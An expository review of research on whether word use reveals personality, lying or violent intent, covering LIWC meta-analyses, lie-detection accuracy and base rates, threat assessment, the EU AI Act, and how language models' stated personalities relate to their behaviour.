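A correlation of 0.14 is easier to judge as a guess about one person. Suppose an evaluator assumes that everyone who uses more angry words than the median is less agreeable than the median, and that everyone else is more agreeable. If both quantities follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-variable version of a bell curve), the evaluator will be right with probability

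$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin |r|}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.14$, a median split on the rate of angry words correctly places people in the more or less agreeable half 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Even someone whose rate is two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2%, has only a 61% chance of being in the less agreeable half. Combining all the LIWC categories, which explain 5.1% of the variance, raises the accuracy of the median split to about 57%.

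Even these figures are slightly high. Questionnaires measure traits imperfectly, which weakens their correlation with anything else, and Koutsoumpis and colleagues corrected for this. Their 0.14 is an estimate of the correlation with a perfectly measured trait, and the uncorrected figure is 0.11.

### Traits and impressions

Koutsoumpis and colleagues also examined how observers rated people's personalities. The strongest correlation between a word category and these ratings ranged from 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the trait, and the word categories explained 38.5% of the variance in the ratings. At a correlation of 0.39, if we predict that people who use a word category more than the median are also rated above the median on the trait, and the rest below it, we are right 62.8% of the time.

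Cue validity is the correlation between a cue and a person's actual trait, for which this research substitutes self-reports. Cue utilization is the correlation between the cue and observers' impressions of that trait. The table compares validity and utilization for some of the cues in the meta-analysis.

| Cue | Trait | Validity (self-reports) | Utilization (observers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry words | Agreeableness | −0.14 | −0.35 |
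| Swear words | Agreeableness | −0.10 | −0.39 |
| "I", "me", "my" | Emotional stability | −0.10 | −0.29 |
| Words of more than six letters | Openness | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Number of words | Extraversion | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Swear words | Extraversion | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | Conscientiousness | −0.06 | 0.13 |

In the first three rows, observers got the direction right but seem to have treated weak clues as strong ones. Swearing was almost unrelated to self-reported extraversion, yet observers rated people who swore more as more extraverted. Conscientious people use slightly fewer tentative words, but observers rated people who used more of them as more conscientious. Only 20 of the 260 pairings of a trait and a word category showed a correlation in both self-reports and observers' ratings. Koutsoumpis and colleagues call these the "kernel of truth".

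Few people describe themselves as disagreeable, so observers may be right where self-reports are wrong. Ratings by close friends would be good evidence about a trait. But when an observer judges a stranger by the stranger's words, a correlation between those words and the rating mostly describes how the observer reasons and can't confirm that the reasoning is sound.

Only two of the five observer studies reported how well observers agreed with the people they rated. In one, which averaged six observers per person, the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.41. In the other, a much larger study with a single observer per person, they ranged from 0.03 to 0.13.

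The 38.5% is also much less certain than the 5.1%. It comes from five samples with 1,637 people, while the self-report figures come from about 84,000. The 95% confidence interval for swearing and observer-rated agreeableness runs from −0.71 to −0.07. When Koutsoumpis and colleagues added a few broader, overlapping word categories, the explained variance in observer-rated agreeableness rose from 39% to 64%, while the self-report figure rose only from 6.5% to 6.6%. This suggests that the observer model was partly fitting noise.

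The gap between writers' traits and readers' impressions of them is still wide enough to matter for personality detectors. A program trained to predict readers' ratings of personality could look quite accurate while learning little more than their stereotypes.

### Does "I" mark a narcissist?

Many people believe that someone who often says "I" must be self-important. According to *The best words* (Underberg, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2020), commentators regularly counted Barack Obama's uses of "I" to illustrate his alleged grandiosity.

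The belief that style reveals personality has some scientific support. Raskin and Shaw (1988), in *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns*, asked 24 men and 24 women to talk for about five minutes on any subject, and then gave them a narcissism questionnaire. As predicted, those with higher scores tended to use more first-person singular pronouns. But in a sample of 48, a correlation has to be about 0.28 or more to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A study of this size can therefore miss a weak link or, if it finds one, make it look much stronger than it is.

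*Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited* (Carey, Brucks et al., 2015) repeated the test with 4,811 people from five laboratories and found a correlation of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). Even at the top of that interval, pronoun use would explain less than 0.2% of the variance in narcissism. The study found no link in any of the contexts sampled, or for "I", "me" and "my" separately. *Could this really be the end?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, said the result ought to end "the nonsense about narcissism and pronoun counts", but doubted that it would.

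The count fails because people use "I" when they apologize, hedge and tell stories, as well as when they boast. "I'm not sure I understood, so I think I should apologize" has four first-person pronouns, while the boast "Nobody else could have saved this company" has none.

Narcissism does not seem to have a strong marker elsewhere in LIWC either. *Linguistic Markers of Grandiose Narcissism* (Holtzman et al., 2019) analysed 15 samples with 4,941 people. People who scored higher on narcissism used slightly more sports words, second-person pronouns and swear words, and slightly fewer anxious and tentative words, but every correlation was below 0.10.

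Business researchers have used pronoun counts to help measure narcissism. Chief executives seldom agree to take personality tests, so researchers look for signs they can measure without the executives' cooperation. In 2007, Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick built a narcissism index for chief executives in the computer industry. Its components included the executive's use of first-person singular pronouns in interviews, the prominence of their photograph in the annual report, their prominence in company press releases, and their pay relative to that of the next-highest-paid executive.

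If Carey and colleagues' result also holds for executives, the pronoun component adds mostly noise. The index's other components might still let it predict, say, which companies made large acquisitions, so its success would not show that pronouns contributed. "I" may mean something different in a chief executive's interview, where "we" is often a natural alternative, but researchers would need separate evidence for that.

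The evidence linking "I" to distress is stronger. Blue's *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress* (2018), a University of Arizona report, describes a link to distress but not to narcissism. In Koutsoumpis and colleagues' data, the correlation between first-person singular pronouns and emotional stability is −0.10, which is one of the larger ones for self-reports but still far too weak to diagnose anyone.

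The link to depression also depends on what people are talking about. *Me, myself, and I*, a pair of studies of self-focused attention, asked people to recall good and bad memories. Among patients with anorexia, those with more symptoms of depression and anxiety used more first-person singular pronouns when recalling a bad memory, but not when recalling a good one. The same pattern appeared in people without depression but not in two samples of patients with depression, the group in which it would be most useful to a clinician.

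### Dark traits on Reddit

Companies that moderate online discussion might like to identify manipulative or cruel users from their writing. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is possible, using 114 Reddit users and their 56,892 comments. The users took a questionnaire that measures four dark traits: calculated manipulation, a sense of entitlement, rage when denied recognition, and enjoyment of cruelty. A separate scale measured trolling.

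Cerulli and colleagues computed 219 features from the comments, more than half of them LIWC categories, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 154. After they corrected for the number of tests, no feature correlated significantly with any dark trait. They also tried three formulas that other researchers had assembled by hand from LIWC categories to estimate narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a manipulative disposition). These failed too; the narcissism formula, for instance, correlated at −0.04 with the questionnaire's entitlement score. They caution that the formulas and the questionnaire define the traits somewhat differently.

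The comments did contain information about behaviour. Users who admitted to posting uncivil comments wrote comments that an automatic classifier scored as more toxic, and they used more negative and moralizing language. Dark traits also correlated with admitted incivility, at up to 0.34, but had no reliable link to the writing. These findings are compatible, because traits can correlate moderately with incivility, and incivility with writing, while the correlation between traits and writing can easily be weak.

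The study was too small to reliably detect a weak link. With 114 people, it had an 80% chance of finding a correlation only if the true value was about 0.31 or more. Finding a correlation of 0.14 with the same probability would take about 400 people, even without correcting for multiple tests. Most participants also had low scores, so few had pronounced dark traits. The result is evidence against a strong marker of dark traits, but it doesn't rule out weak ones like those for the Big Five.

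### What larger vocabularies add

Open-vocabulary methods, such as Schwartz and colleagues' analysis of Facebook messages, can pick up words and phrases outside LIWC's lists. In that analysis, neurotic people disproportionately wrote "sick of", emotionally stable people mentioned basketball, church and meetings more often, and introverts more often mentioned anime and manga. An earlier study of bloggers found that agreeable people used the word "hug" more, which LIWC would have missed because it had no category for physical affection.

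Such methods seem to predict personality somewhat better. *Can personality traits be measured by analyzing written language?* (Moreno, Martínez Huertas and colleagues, 2021) combined 23 estimates from various computational methods and found average correlations between 0.26 and 0.30 for the five traits. At a correlation of 0.30, guessing whether someone is above or below the median on a trait would be right about 60% of the time. The 5.1% of variance explained in the other analysis corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. The two analyses covered different studies, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to what the newer methods add.

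*Inferring grandiose narcissism from text* (2020) compared LIWC with a machine-learning model on the same 471 people. LIWC predicted narcissism no better than chance. The machine-learning model did better but explained only 4.3% of the variance.

Much of the gain probably comes from what people write about. A liking for manga may well be a clue to introversion, but it is not a feature of style. A company that screened job applications with an open-vocabulary model would partly be judging applicants by their hobbies and religion. The model would also have less information to use if everyone wrote about the same subject.

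### The same traits in different media

A personality score inferred from text also depends on where the text appeared. *On the Stability of Online Language Features* (Haber, 2015) compared Twitter posts, emails from the energy company Enron, and the blogs, forums and wikis of another large company. Profanity was 70 times as common on Twitter as in the business texts. The frequency of words such as "should" and "would" differed by a factor of nearly two even between that company's blogs and its forums.

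Haber then applied a published model that infers the Big Five from LIWC scores. An openness score that was high for Twitter would have been low for a wiki, and the reverse was true of extraversion. He couldn't compare the same people across media, so some of the difference may be real. For example, wiki editors may be more open than the average Twitter user. But the conventions of a medium will also affect any personality scores based on word rates, so Haber recommends adjusting the scores separately for each medium.

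Such an adjustment may not be enough, because the cues can change in strength. In Koutsoumpis and colleagues' data, the correlation between angry words and conscientiousness was −0.15 in informal language and −0.05 in more formal language. The correlation between extraversion and word count was 0.23 in speech but only 0.03 in writing. Observers who associate many words with extraversion may therefore be applying a rule that works better in conversation than in writing.

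Haber also measured how much text a stable score requires by comparing scores from samples of a person's writing with the score from a larger body of their text. The average discrepancy fell below 10 percentile points once a sample had 4,000 to 5,000 words. The admissions essays in Pennebaker and colleagues' study averaged 558 words. Messages written close together also resembled each other more than messages spread over time, so 5,000 words from one week are less informative than 5,000 words from a year.

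As a joke, Koutsoumpis and colleagues ended their supplement by running LIWC on their own article and inferring a personality profile for its six authors. A third of the words had more than six letters, "suggesting high Openness to Experience". This illustrates the problem with register, because almost any article in a psychology journal would get the same result.

### What survives a rewrite

Language models have made it much easier for writers to disguise their personality, which should otherwise be difficult if small words are hard to control. A writer can now ask a model to rephrase everything at once. Sourati and colleagues tested what happens to the markers when GPT-3.5, Llama 2 or Gemini rewrites a text. Their texts came from writers whose personality, empathy, moral values, age, gender or political affiliation was known, and included an expanded set of Pennebaker and King's student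 essays. They told the model either to correct the grammar and make other necessary revisions or simply to rephrase the text.

Classifiers trained on the original texts did worse on the rewritten ones, but still better than chance. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases found, fell by six percentage points. Correcting the grammar preserved more of the signal than rephrasing did.

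The link between neuroticism and negative-emotion words survived all three models and both instructions, but the link between openness and long words disappeared, perhaps because the models used long words in everyone's text. A few links appeared that were not in the original texts, such as one between age and the use of "we". The links that survived may tend to depend on content, since a model that rephrases a complaint will usually keep the complaint. There are exceptions, such as the link between gender and articles.

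*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that rewriting weakened predictions of a writer's age more than predictions of any other trait tested. The F1 score for age group was already poor at 0.351, and it fell by about a quarter to 0.260.

Rewriting can also push the guesses in a particular direction. In Sourati and colleagues' study, when rewriting made a classifier's correct guess wrong, the new guess tended to be that the writer was older, less empathetic or a Democrat. Someone who asks a model to tidy up a cover letter may therefore unintentionally change the personality inferred from it.

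## Does writing style reveal an intent to deceive or to do harm?

On average, liars write slightly differently from people telling the truth. The differences are too small to show whether a particular statement is a lie, and some reverse when the setting changes. An intention to deceive may last for only one sentence, so there is even less text to judge it by than there is for a personality trait.

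People are poor at detecting lies. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, cites a review of more than 24,000 judgements in which people were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of true stories but only 48% of lies. Police and insurers could use a program that did clearly better, and researchers have been trying to build one since at least 1974.

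### Why lies might sound different

Most of the theories begin with the fact that lying takes mental effort. Someone describing a real event can draw on memory, but a liar has to invent the event, keep it consistent with what the listener already knows, and watch how the listener reacts. According to the cognitive load theory, this leaves less attention for wording, so lies should be shorter and simpler, with a narrower vocabulary and fewer words that draw distinctions, such as "but", "except" and "without".

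Liars may also avoid putting themselves in the story. The distancing theory predicts that they use "I" and "we" less, and "he" and "they" more. According to a related theory, liars feel guilty or afraid of getting caught, so they unintentionally use more negative words.

Another prediction comes from research on reality monitoring, the process by which people distinguish their memories of real events from things they have only imagined. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds, and details about time and place. If stories follow the same pattern, invented ones should contain fewer sensory words.

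These theories sometimes make opposite predictions. Reality monitoring predicts fewer verbs of motion in lies, because walking and driving are concrete details. Cognitive load theory predicts more, because simple actions are easy to string together. Someone who picked a theory after seeing the data could explain either result.

Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003) tested several of these ideas in *Lying Words*. In five studies, people lied or told the truth about their views on abortion, their feelings about friends, or a staged theft. Using LIWC counts, the researchers correctly classified 61% of statements overall, and 67% when all were about the same topic. Liars referred to themselves less, told less complex stories and used more negative-emotion words. They also referred to other people less, the opposite of what distancing predicts.

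### What 44 studies found

Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2015), in *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?*, combined 44 sets of data in which software had counted words in true and false accounts. The accounts numbered 11,680, and the analysis covered 79 cues. The table shows some of the main results, most of them calculated without outlying studies. The last column converts each effect size, $g$, into the accuracy of a judge who relied on that cue alone and saw equal numbers of truths and lies:

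$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(g/2)$$

| Cue | Predicted in lies | Found in lies | Size of effect | Studies | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of content words | Less | Less | 0.48 | 7 | 59.5% |
| Angry words | More | More | 0.27 | 12 | 55.4% |
| Number of words | Fewer | Fewer | 0.24 | 42 | 54.8% |
| "But", "except", "without" | Fewer | Fewer | 0.24 | 18 | 54.8% |
| Words about hearing | Fewer | Fewer | 0.17 | 11 | 53.4% |
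| First-person pronouns | Fewer | Fewer | 0.14 | 22 | 52.8% |
| Type-token ratio | Lower | Lower | 0.14 | 22 | 52.8% |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | More | Fewer | 0.13 | 19 | 52.6% |
| Third-person pronouns | More | More | 0.10 | 26 | 52.0% |
| Average sentence length | Shorter | No clear difference | 0.05 | 15 | 51.0% |
| Words about place | Fewer | No clear difference | 0.04 | 22 | 50.8% |

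The cognitive load theory had the most support. The emotional theory was partly right, since liars used more angry words but not more anxious or sad ones. The distancing theory had some support, though the result for third-person pronouns contradicts Newman and colleagues. Reality monitoring had little support. Liars and truth-tellers showed no clear difference in their use of words about seeing, feeling, time and place, perhaps because counting words without their context is a crude way to measure detail.

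Even the successful predictions concern small effects. Across all 1,093 measurements, the average effect was −0.01, because positive and negative results cancelled out. When Hauch ignored the signs, the average rose to 0.26, which she describes as the highest it could have been if every result had gone in the predicted direction. That figure is probably still too high. The average study had about 82 true and 75 false accounts. In studies of that size, sampling error would produce an average of roughly 0.13 with the signs ignored, even if none of the cues were related to lying.

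### Vocabulary and sentence length

Lies had slightly lower type-token ratios, even though liars wrote less and shorter texts have higher ratios. With the Heaps values used earlier, cutting an account by 10% raises its ratio by about 3%. The real difference in vocabulary may therefore be larger than 0.14.

A pattern in the appendices by Hauch and colleagues fits this explanation. Some studies compared liars with different people who told the truth, while others had the same people do both.

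| Design | Truthful accounts longer by | Truthful accounts' type-token ratio higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Same people | 0.36 | −0.08 |

(All figures are standardized differences.) In studies that compared different people, truthful and deceptive accounts were similar in length, and the truthful ones had a higher type-token ratio. In studies that compared accounts by the same people, the lies were much shorter and the gap in the ratio disappeared. The difference in length could have hidden a real difference in the ratio. This reading is only plausible, because the columns draw on different sets of studies, and confirming it would require repeating the comparison with MATTR or MTLD.

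Comparing people with themselves removes differences between individuals, so the gap the table shows in the other studies may instead have come from the particular people who were asked to lie. The effect also differed between unpublished studies (0.24) and published ones (0.03). Under either reading, these results don't justify using a low type-token ratio as a sign of lying.

Variety of content words had the largest effect in the main table, but it comes from only seven studies.

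Sentence length is an even weaker cue. Across all 16 studies, true accounts had slightly longer sentences, by 0.10, a statistically significant difference. Without one outlying study, the difference fell to 0.05 and was no longer significant. The length results are also hard to reconcile, because liars used fewer words but more sentences, which should have made their sentences noticeably shorter. The three results came from different sets of studies, however, and only nine studies counted sentences. Hauch lists "fewer sentences" among the findings that support cognitive load, but her own analysis found that liars used more.

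### Cues that change direction

The use of "I" is probably the best-known cue to lying, but it is among the least dependable. When the same people told truths and lies, they used "I", "me" and "my" less in the lies, by 0.28, but when researchers compared different people, the liars used these words more, by 0.70. Liars also used them less when describing negative events and more when describing neutral ones. An investigator who distrusted every suspect who avoided "I" would therefore be using a rule that works in some experiments and fails badly in others.

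The link between lying and negative-emotion words also depended on the subject, with liars using more of them mainly when the event was unpleasant. This cue is hard to apply to an insurance claim for a burglary, for example, because an honest victim also has good reason to sound upset.

Motivation is a particular concern because most liars in experiments have little to lose. Lies were shorter than truths by 0.47 in studies that gave people no incentive to be convincing, but by only 0.18 in studies with highly motivated liars. People with a strong reason to lie may take more care to give a full account. Some other cues, including the type-token ratio, were stronger when motivation was high, but very few of the studies involved highly motivated liars.

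Even the choice of program seemed to matter. Lies contained fewer words than truthful accounts in studies that used general-purpose software, but more in studies that used software designed to detect deception. Word counts can hardly differ that much between programs, so the likely explanation, which Hauch also gives, is that researchers used the specialised programs on different kinds of account.

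All but four of the data sets were in English. Hauch cites a study in which White British participants used first-person pronouns most when they told the truth, while North African participants used them most when they lied. In Spanish, the verb ending often makes a separate pronoun unnecessary, so counting pronouns would miss many self-references.

### What machine learning adds

Machine learning combines many weak cues, which should work better than relying on one. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect deception this way. They found 289 reports describing 6,136 models and could combine the results of 3,653 of them, tested on 97 datasets. All of these models judged statements by people. The review excluded deception by language models, which researchers study as a possible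 sign of misalignment.

Combining cues clearly improves accuracy. The pooled accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for equal numbers of truths and lies, where guessing would score 50%. Loconte and colleagues compare this with 55.2% for single cues counted with a dictionary. The 55.2% is a generous estimate because they derived it from an effect size of 0.26, the same figure that Hauch and colleagues reached by ignoring whether each effect was positive or negative.

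Slower methods are about as accurate. In one, trained raters look for features such as the amount of detail, and accuracy averages about 70%. In another, interviewers make the conversation more demanding so that lying becomes harder, and accuracy averages about 71%. Loconte and colleagues infer from these similar results that verbal lie detection can reach at most 70% to 75% accuracy.

Many of the 3,653 models scored above the 74.4% average, which includes poor models and badly labelled data, so "ceiling" is too strong a word for it. The results show that typical accuracy has not risen much in 25 years despite better software, but they can't show how accurate a good model could be on good data.

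Loconte and colleagues also estimated how accuracy varied with study design. Most of the predictions in the next table are higher than the pooled figure of 74.4% because they average over the data as researchers collected them, including datasets with many more truths than lies or the reverse. They are useful for comparing designs, but should not be compared with the pooled figure.

| Feature of the study | Predicted accuracy |
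|---|---|
| Experiment in person | 62.0% |
| Experiment online | 80.5% |
| Simple linguistic features, such as LIWC categories | 78.0% |
| Embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers | 79.5% |
| Older statistical models | 79.9% |
| Transformer models such as BERT, usually trained further on examples of lies | 83.4% |
| Large language models, mostly used with a prompt alone | 78.7% |
| Test on other statements from the same dataset | 81.1% |
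| Test on a different dataset | 76.4% |

Using embeddings, a more sophisticated way to represent text, instead of simple features raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. For a court or an employer that has to explain its decisions, that gain is too small to justify losing the ability to see which words mattered. The source of the statements made a much larger difference, with accuracy 18.5 points higher for online experiments than for in-person ones, possibly because online experiments supply more examples to learn from.

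The models also had trouble with unequal classes. If 90% of statements belonged to one class, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% that a program would have scored by always naming the larger class.

### How does anyone know which statements were lies?

To train a lie detector, researchers need statements that they know to be true or false. Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements that someone could fully check. In such a study, participants might describe a video that the researchers had also watched.

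In a further 110 reports, researchers simply told some participants to lie and others to be honest. The label on each account reflects what the researcher asked for, which may differ from what the participant did. A person told to lie may retell a real holiday and change the destination, so that most of the account is true and has all the sensory detail of a real memory. Honest participants can also add things that never happened.

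Another 75 reports used labels inferred from sources such as court verdicts or raters' opinions. A program trained on raters' opinions learns which statements people find suspicious. Since people are right only about 54% of the time, the program may score well by reproducing their mistakes, just as a personality detector may learn readers' stereotypes.

Loconte and colleagues found that measured accuracy depended on how the statements had been labeled. Compared with checkable statements, predicted accuracy was 5.7 points higher when researchers had assigned people to lie but had not checked whether they did, and 5.2 points lower when researchers had inferred the labels from a plausible source. For labels from unreliable sources, their model predicts an accuracy of 12.8%. That figure should not be taken literally, because a detector that is wrong 87% of the time would be right 87% of the time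 if its answers were reversed. Nearly all of those labels came from data found online, so the analysis could not separate the effect of the label type from the effect of using online data.

The most popular dataset, a collection of hotel reviews used in about a quarter of all the reports, has an even simpler flaw. Its genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, while paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones, so a classifier can do well by learning how the two groups of writers differ. Real guests might mention parking and breakfast, while people working for a small fee might repeat the hotel's advertising. Those differences would be of little use for detecting fake reviews by a hotel's own staff.

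### What happens on new data

Researchers tested only 24% of the models on a different dataset, and accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 points. That average includes some complete failures. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which a model that could recognise false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about what people intended to do.

In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) trained a classifier with hand-chosen linguistic features on conversations from Mafia, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest. They then tested it on 2,384 messages from a similar game, Avalon. The classifier labelled every message true, so it caught no lies, but its accuracy was still 82% because 82% of the messages were truthful. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on truths and its accuracy on lies, was 50%.

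The training labels were part of the problem, because Clay and colleagues had marked everything a mafia player wrote as deceptive, even a greeting such as "hello". In Avalon, players on both sides have reasons to lie, so a classifier that had learned to recognise a role would be little help in detecting lies.

They also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the same messages. Its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.5% when it could read the earlier conversation, an improvement that the abstract reports as "up to 31%". Its balanced accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 52.5%, because Gemini had mostly just labelled more messages as true.

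Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that both people and language models can change a deception classifier's output by rewording statements.

### From 74.4% to an accusation

Suppose an insurer screens 10,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. Suppose also that its detector correctly identifies 74.4% of lies and 74.4% of truths. (The pooled figure doesn't guarantee that the two rates are equal, but this is the simplest assumption.)

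| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| True statements | 2,534 | 7,366 | 9,900 |
| Total | 2,608 | 7,392 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 74 lies and 2,534 honest people, so about 3% of its flags are right. In an experiment where half the statements were lies, 74.4% of the same detector's flags would be right.

The flag raises the probability of a lie from 1% to about 3%. An insurer might reasonably use it to decide which claims to check first, if checking is cheap and does the customer no harm, but refusing a claim because of the flag would be indefensible. For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of true statements, instead of the 25.6% it flags in the example, while still catching 74.4% of lies.

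Loconte and colleagues argue that computational models are still the best option because unaided human judgement is worse. This is fair if someone has to judge a statement by its words alone, but an insurer, for example, can usually ask for other evidence, such as a receipt.

### False reviews by people and by a model

When a language model describes a pleasant stay at a hotel, the review is false whatever the hotel is like, because the model has never stayed anywhere. In *Linguistic Markers of Inherently False AI Communication and Intentionally False Human Communication*, Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2024) call such text "inherently false" and distinguish it from a review by a person who sets out to mislead.

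Researchers compared hotel reviews by ChatGPT with reviews by people. ChatGPT's reviews were more emotional and descriptive, had a more analytic style and were harder to read. Using these features, the researchers could tell machine reviews from human ones with over 80% accuracy.

The cues would mislead someone looking for lies. Reality monitoring treats rich description as a sign of real experience, yet the AI-generated reviews, which drew on no experience, were more descriptive. The classifier also identifies only the source of a review, not the intent behind it. Fake reviews that a hotel owner requests from a chatbot may look much the same as reviews it writes from guests' honest notes, though only the owner intends to deceive.

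### Threats and lone offenders

Threat assessors try to judge whether someone who has written something alarming is likely to act on it. A threat often states an intention openly, so the difficulty is identifying the few people who mean it. This requires comparing threatening writers who went on to act with those who did not.

In 1991, Park Dietz and colleagues compared the content of letters, rather than counts of function words, with whether the writers tried to meet the recipients. One study examined 214 people who had sent threatening or otherwise inappropriate letters to Hollywood celebrities. Threats in the letters did not predict whether the writer would try to meet the celebrity in person. In a study of 86 people who had written such letters to members of the US Congress, those who made threats were less likely to seek a meeting. Trying to meet someone is not the same as attacking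 them, and most of these people never became violent. Still, if explicit threats are such a poor guide to what their writers will do, sentence length is unlikely to be a good one.

More recent work uses software such as *The Grievance Dictionary* (van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues, 2021), which works like LIWC but has categories suited to violence and grievance. Threat assessment professionals suggested the categories, and 2,318 participants rated how well 20,502 words fitted them. The researchers found strong evidence that violent and non-violent people's texts differed in several categories. They describe the dictionary's performance at classifying texts as promising but in need of improvement.

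Such results depend heavily on who the non-violent writers are. A program that can tell a lone attacker's manifesto from a student's essay is little use to the police, who need to tell the manifesto from the writing of someone equally angry who will never hurt anyone. Few well-known lone attackers have left long texts, so a classifier may also learn the habits of a handful of individuals.

The low base rate is an even greater obstacle to predicting attacks than to detecting lies. Suppose 10 of 10,000 angry writers will commit an attack. A program that correctly classified 90% of attackers and 90% of everyone else would be remarkably accurate, but it would flag 9 future attackers and 999 other people. Professionals therefore also look for evidence outside the text, such as whether the writer has bought a weapon or visited the target.

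Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act forbids the sale or use of AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime, if they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. It does not forbid systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

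This rule would probably ban a program that inferred hostility from people's forum posts and ranked them by their risk of violence, but probably not one that helped detectives analyse a threatening letter already in evidence. The word "solely" makes it debatable whether the rule covers systems that combine a personality score with other information. Lie detection comes under a different part of the Act, which classes "polygraphs or similar tools" used by the police as high-risk systems but does not ban them.

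## Does a language model's style reveal its character or alignment?

A language model's style is weak evidence of how the model will behave. A chatbot can go from formal to flippant after one line of instructions, and its behaviour may not change with its tone. Style is more useful for noticing that a model has changed than for working out what it is like.

### Two meanings of "character"

People who call a chatbot warm or blunt may be describing the register it writes in or its disposition. A disposition is a tendency to act in certain ways across many situations, such as admitting a mistake when hiding it would be easier. Alignment is a matter of disposition, and a courteous model may still write a fraudulent letter that a blunt one would refuse to write.

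A disposition need not produce the same behaviour everywhere. Whole Trait Theory, developed to describe people, treats a trait as the full spread of someone's momentary states. An extraverted person may be quiet at a funeral and still talk more than most people over a year. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) applies this theory to language models. If the theory does fit them, a single conversation is poor evidence of a model's disposition.

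Developers also usually give a chatbot a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. The same model can be a patient tutor under one system prompt and a sarcastic pirate under another. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a claim about character applies to the model itself or to the model with its system prompt.

### Same self-report, different behaviour

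The simplest way to measure a model's personality is to give it a questionnaire designed for people. Li, Liu and colleagues (*BIG5-CHAT*, 2024) used two such questionnaires to check whether they had given models particular Big Five traits. They trained models on 846,304 Facebook posts, each paired with its author's personality scores, to imitate high and low scorers. They then used these models to steer a larger one as it wrote 100,000 short replies in everyday scenarios.

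Li and colleagues tried three ways of giving a trait to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. The first was a prompt such as "You are a person with high neuroticism." The second, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate replies that showed the trait. The third, direct preference optimization, trained it to make those replies more likely than ones that showed the opposite trait. The trained models also received a prompt that named the trait.

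All three methods produced the maximum neuroticism score on one of the questionnaires. The table compares that score with the model's average result on two mathematics tests.

| Method | Neuroticism score (1 to 5) | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| No trait assigned | 2.1 | 59.8% |
| Prompt | 5.0 | 29.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.0 | 59.4% |
| Direct preference optimization | 5.0 | 22.1% |

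The three "neurotic" versions described themselves in the same way on the questionnaire, but one did mathematics as well as the original model and the other two did far worse. The low scores may not reflect worse reasoning, because a model acting anxious might fill its answer with worries and never give a number in the form the test requires. Even so, the questionnaire did not reveal this large difference in behaviour.

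Li and colleagues found that versions of a model assigned high conscientiousness or low neuroticism tended to do better on reasoning tests, as people with those traits do. This links an assigned trait to behaviour, but the strength of the link depended heavily on the method used to assign the trait. With supervised fine-tuning, the high-neuroticism version scored 59.4% in mathematics and the low-neuroticism version scored 65.3%. With a prompt, they scored 29.1% and 61.8%.

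Questionnaires can also be circular. Li and colleagues tested prompts made of keywords, such as "tense, nervous, anxious", many of which also appear in the questionnaires. With these prompts, the 70B model scored 5.0 on every trait set to high and between 1.0 and 1.1 on every trait set to low. They warn against relying on such results because the prompts practically supply the answers.

To check personality without questionnaires, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to infer it from text. It was right 93.8% of the time on unseen Facebook posts, but a version trained on student essays was right only 50% to 60% of the time. Li and colleagues blame the essays, but the lower accuracy is roughly in line with research on human writing, and 93.8% is suspiciously high for short posts. The classifier may have recognised authors whose posts were in both the training and test sets, or a program may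 have calculated the personality scores from the words in the posts. In either case, the classifier could measure how closely a model imitates those posts without measuring personality.

### A LIWC personality score, step by step

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the BIG5-CHAT dialogues. They subtracted the original model's weights from those of each trained version and called the difference a personality vector. Adding the vector to a model's weights is meant to give the model that version's trait, more strongly if the vector is first multiplied by a larger number.

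They measured the result by giving the model the questionnaire as an interview and having GPT-4o score its answers. They also asked the model to describe itself in 300 words and ran LIWC on the text.

Sun and colleagues' score for each trait combines five LIWC categories. For each category, they find the lowest and highest rates in the texts they are comparing, and convert every text's rate to a number between 0 and 1. The trait score is the average of the five numbers:

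$$s = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{f_i - \min(f_i)}{\max(f_i) - \min(f_i)}$$

Here is an agreeableness score for an invented self-introduction.

| Category | Rate in this text | Lowest and highest rates | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 1% | 0% and 4% | 0.25 |
| Friends | 1% | 0% and 4% | 0.25 |
| Politeness | 2% | 0% and 4% | 0.50 |
| Positive tone | 8% | 2% and 10% | 0.75 |
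| Social words | 13% | 4% and 16% | 0.75 |
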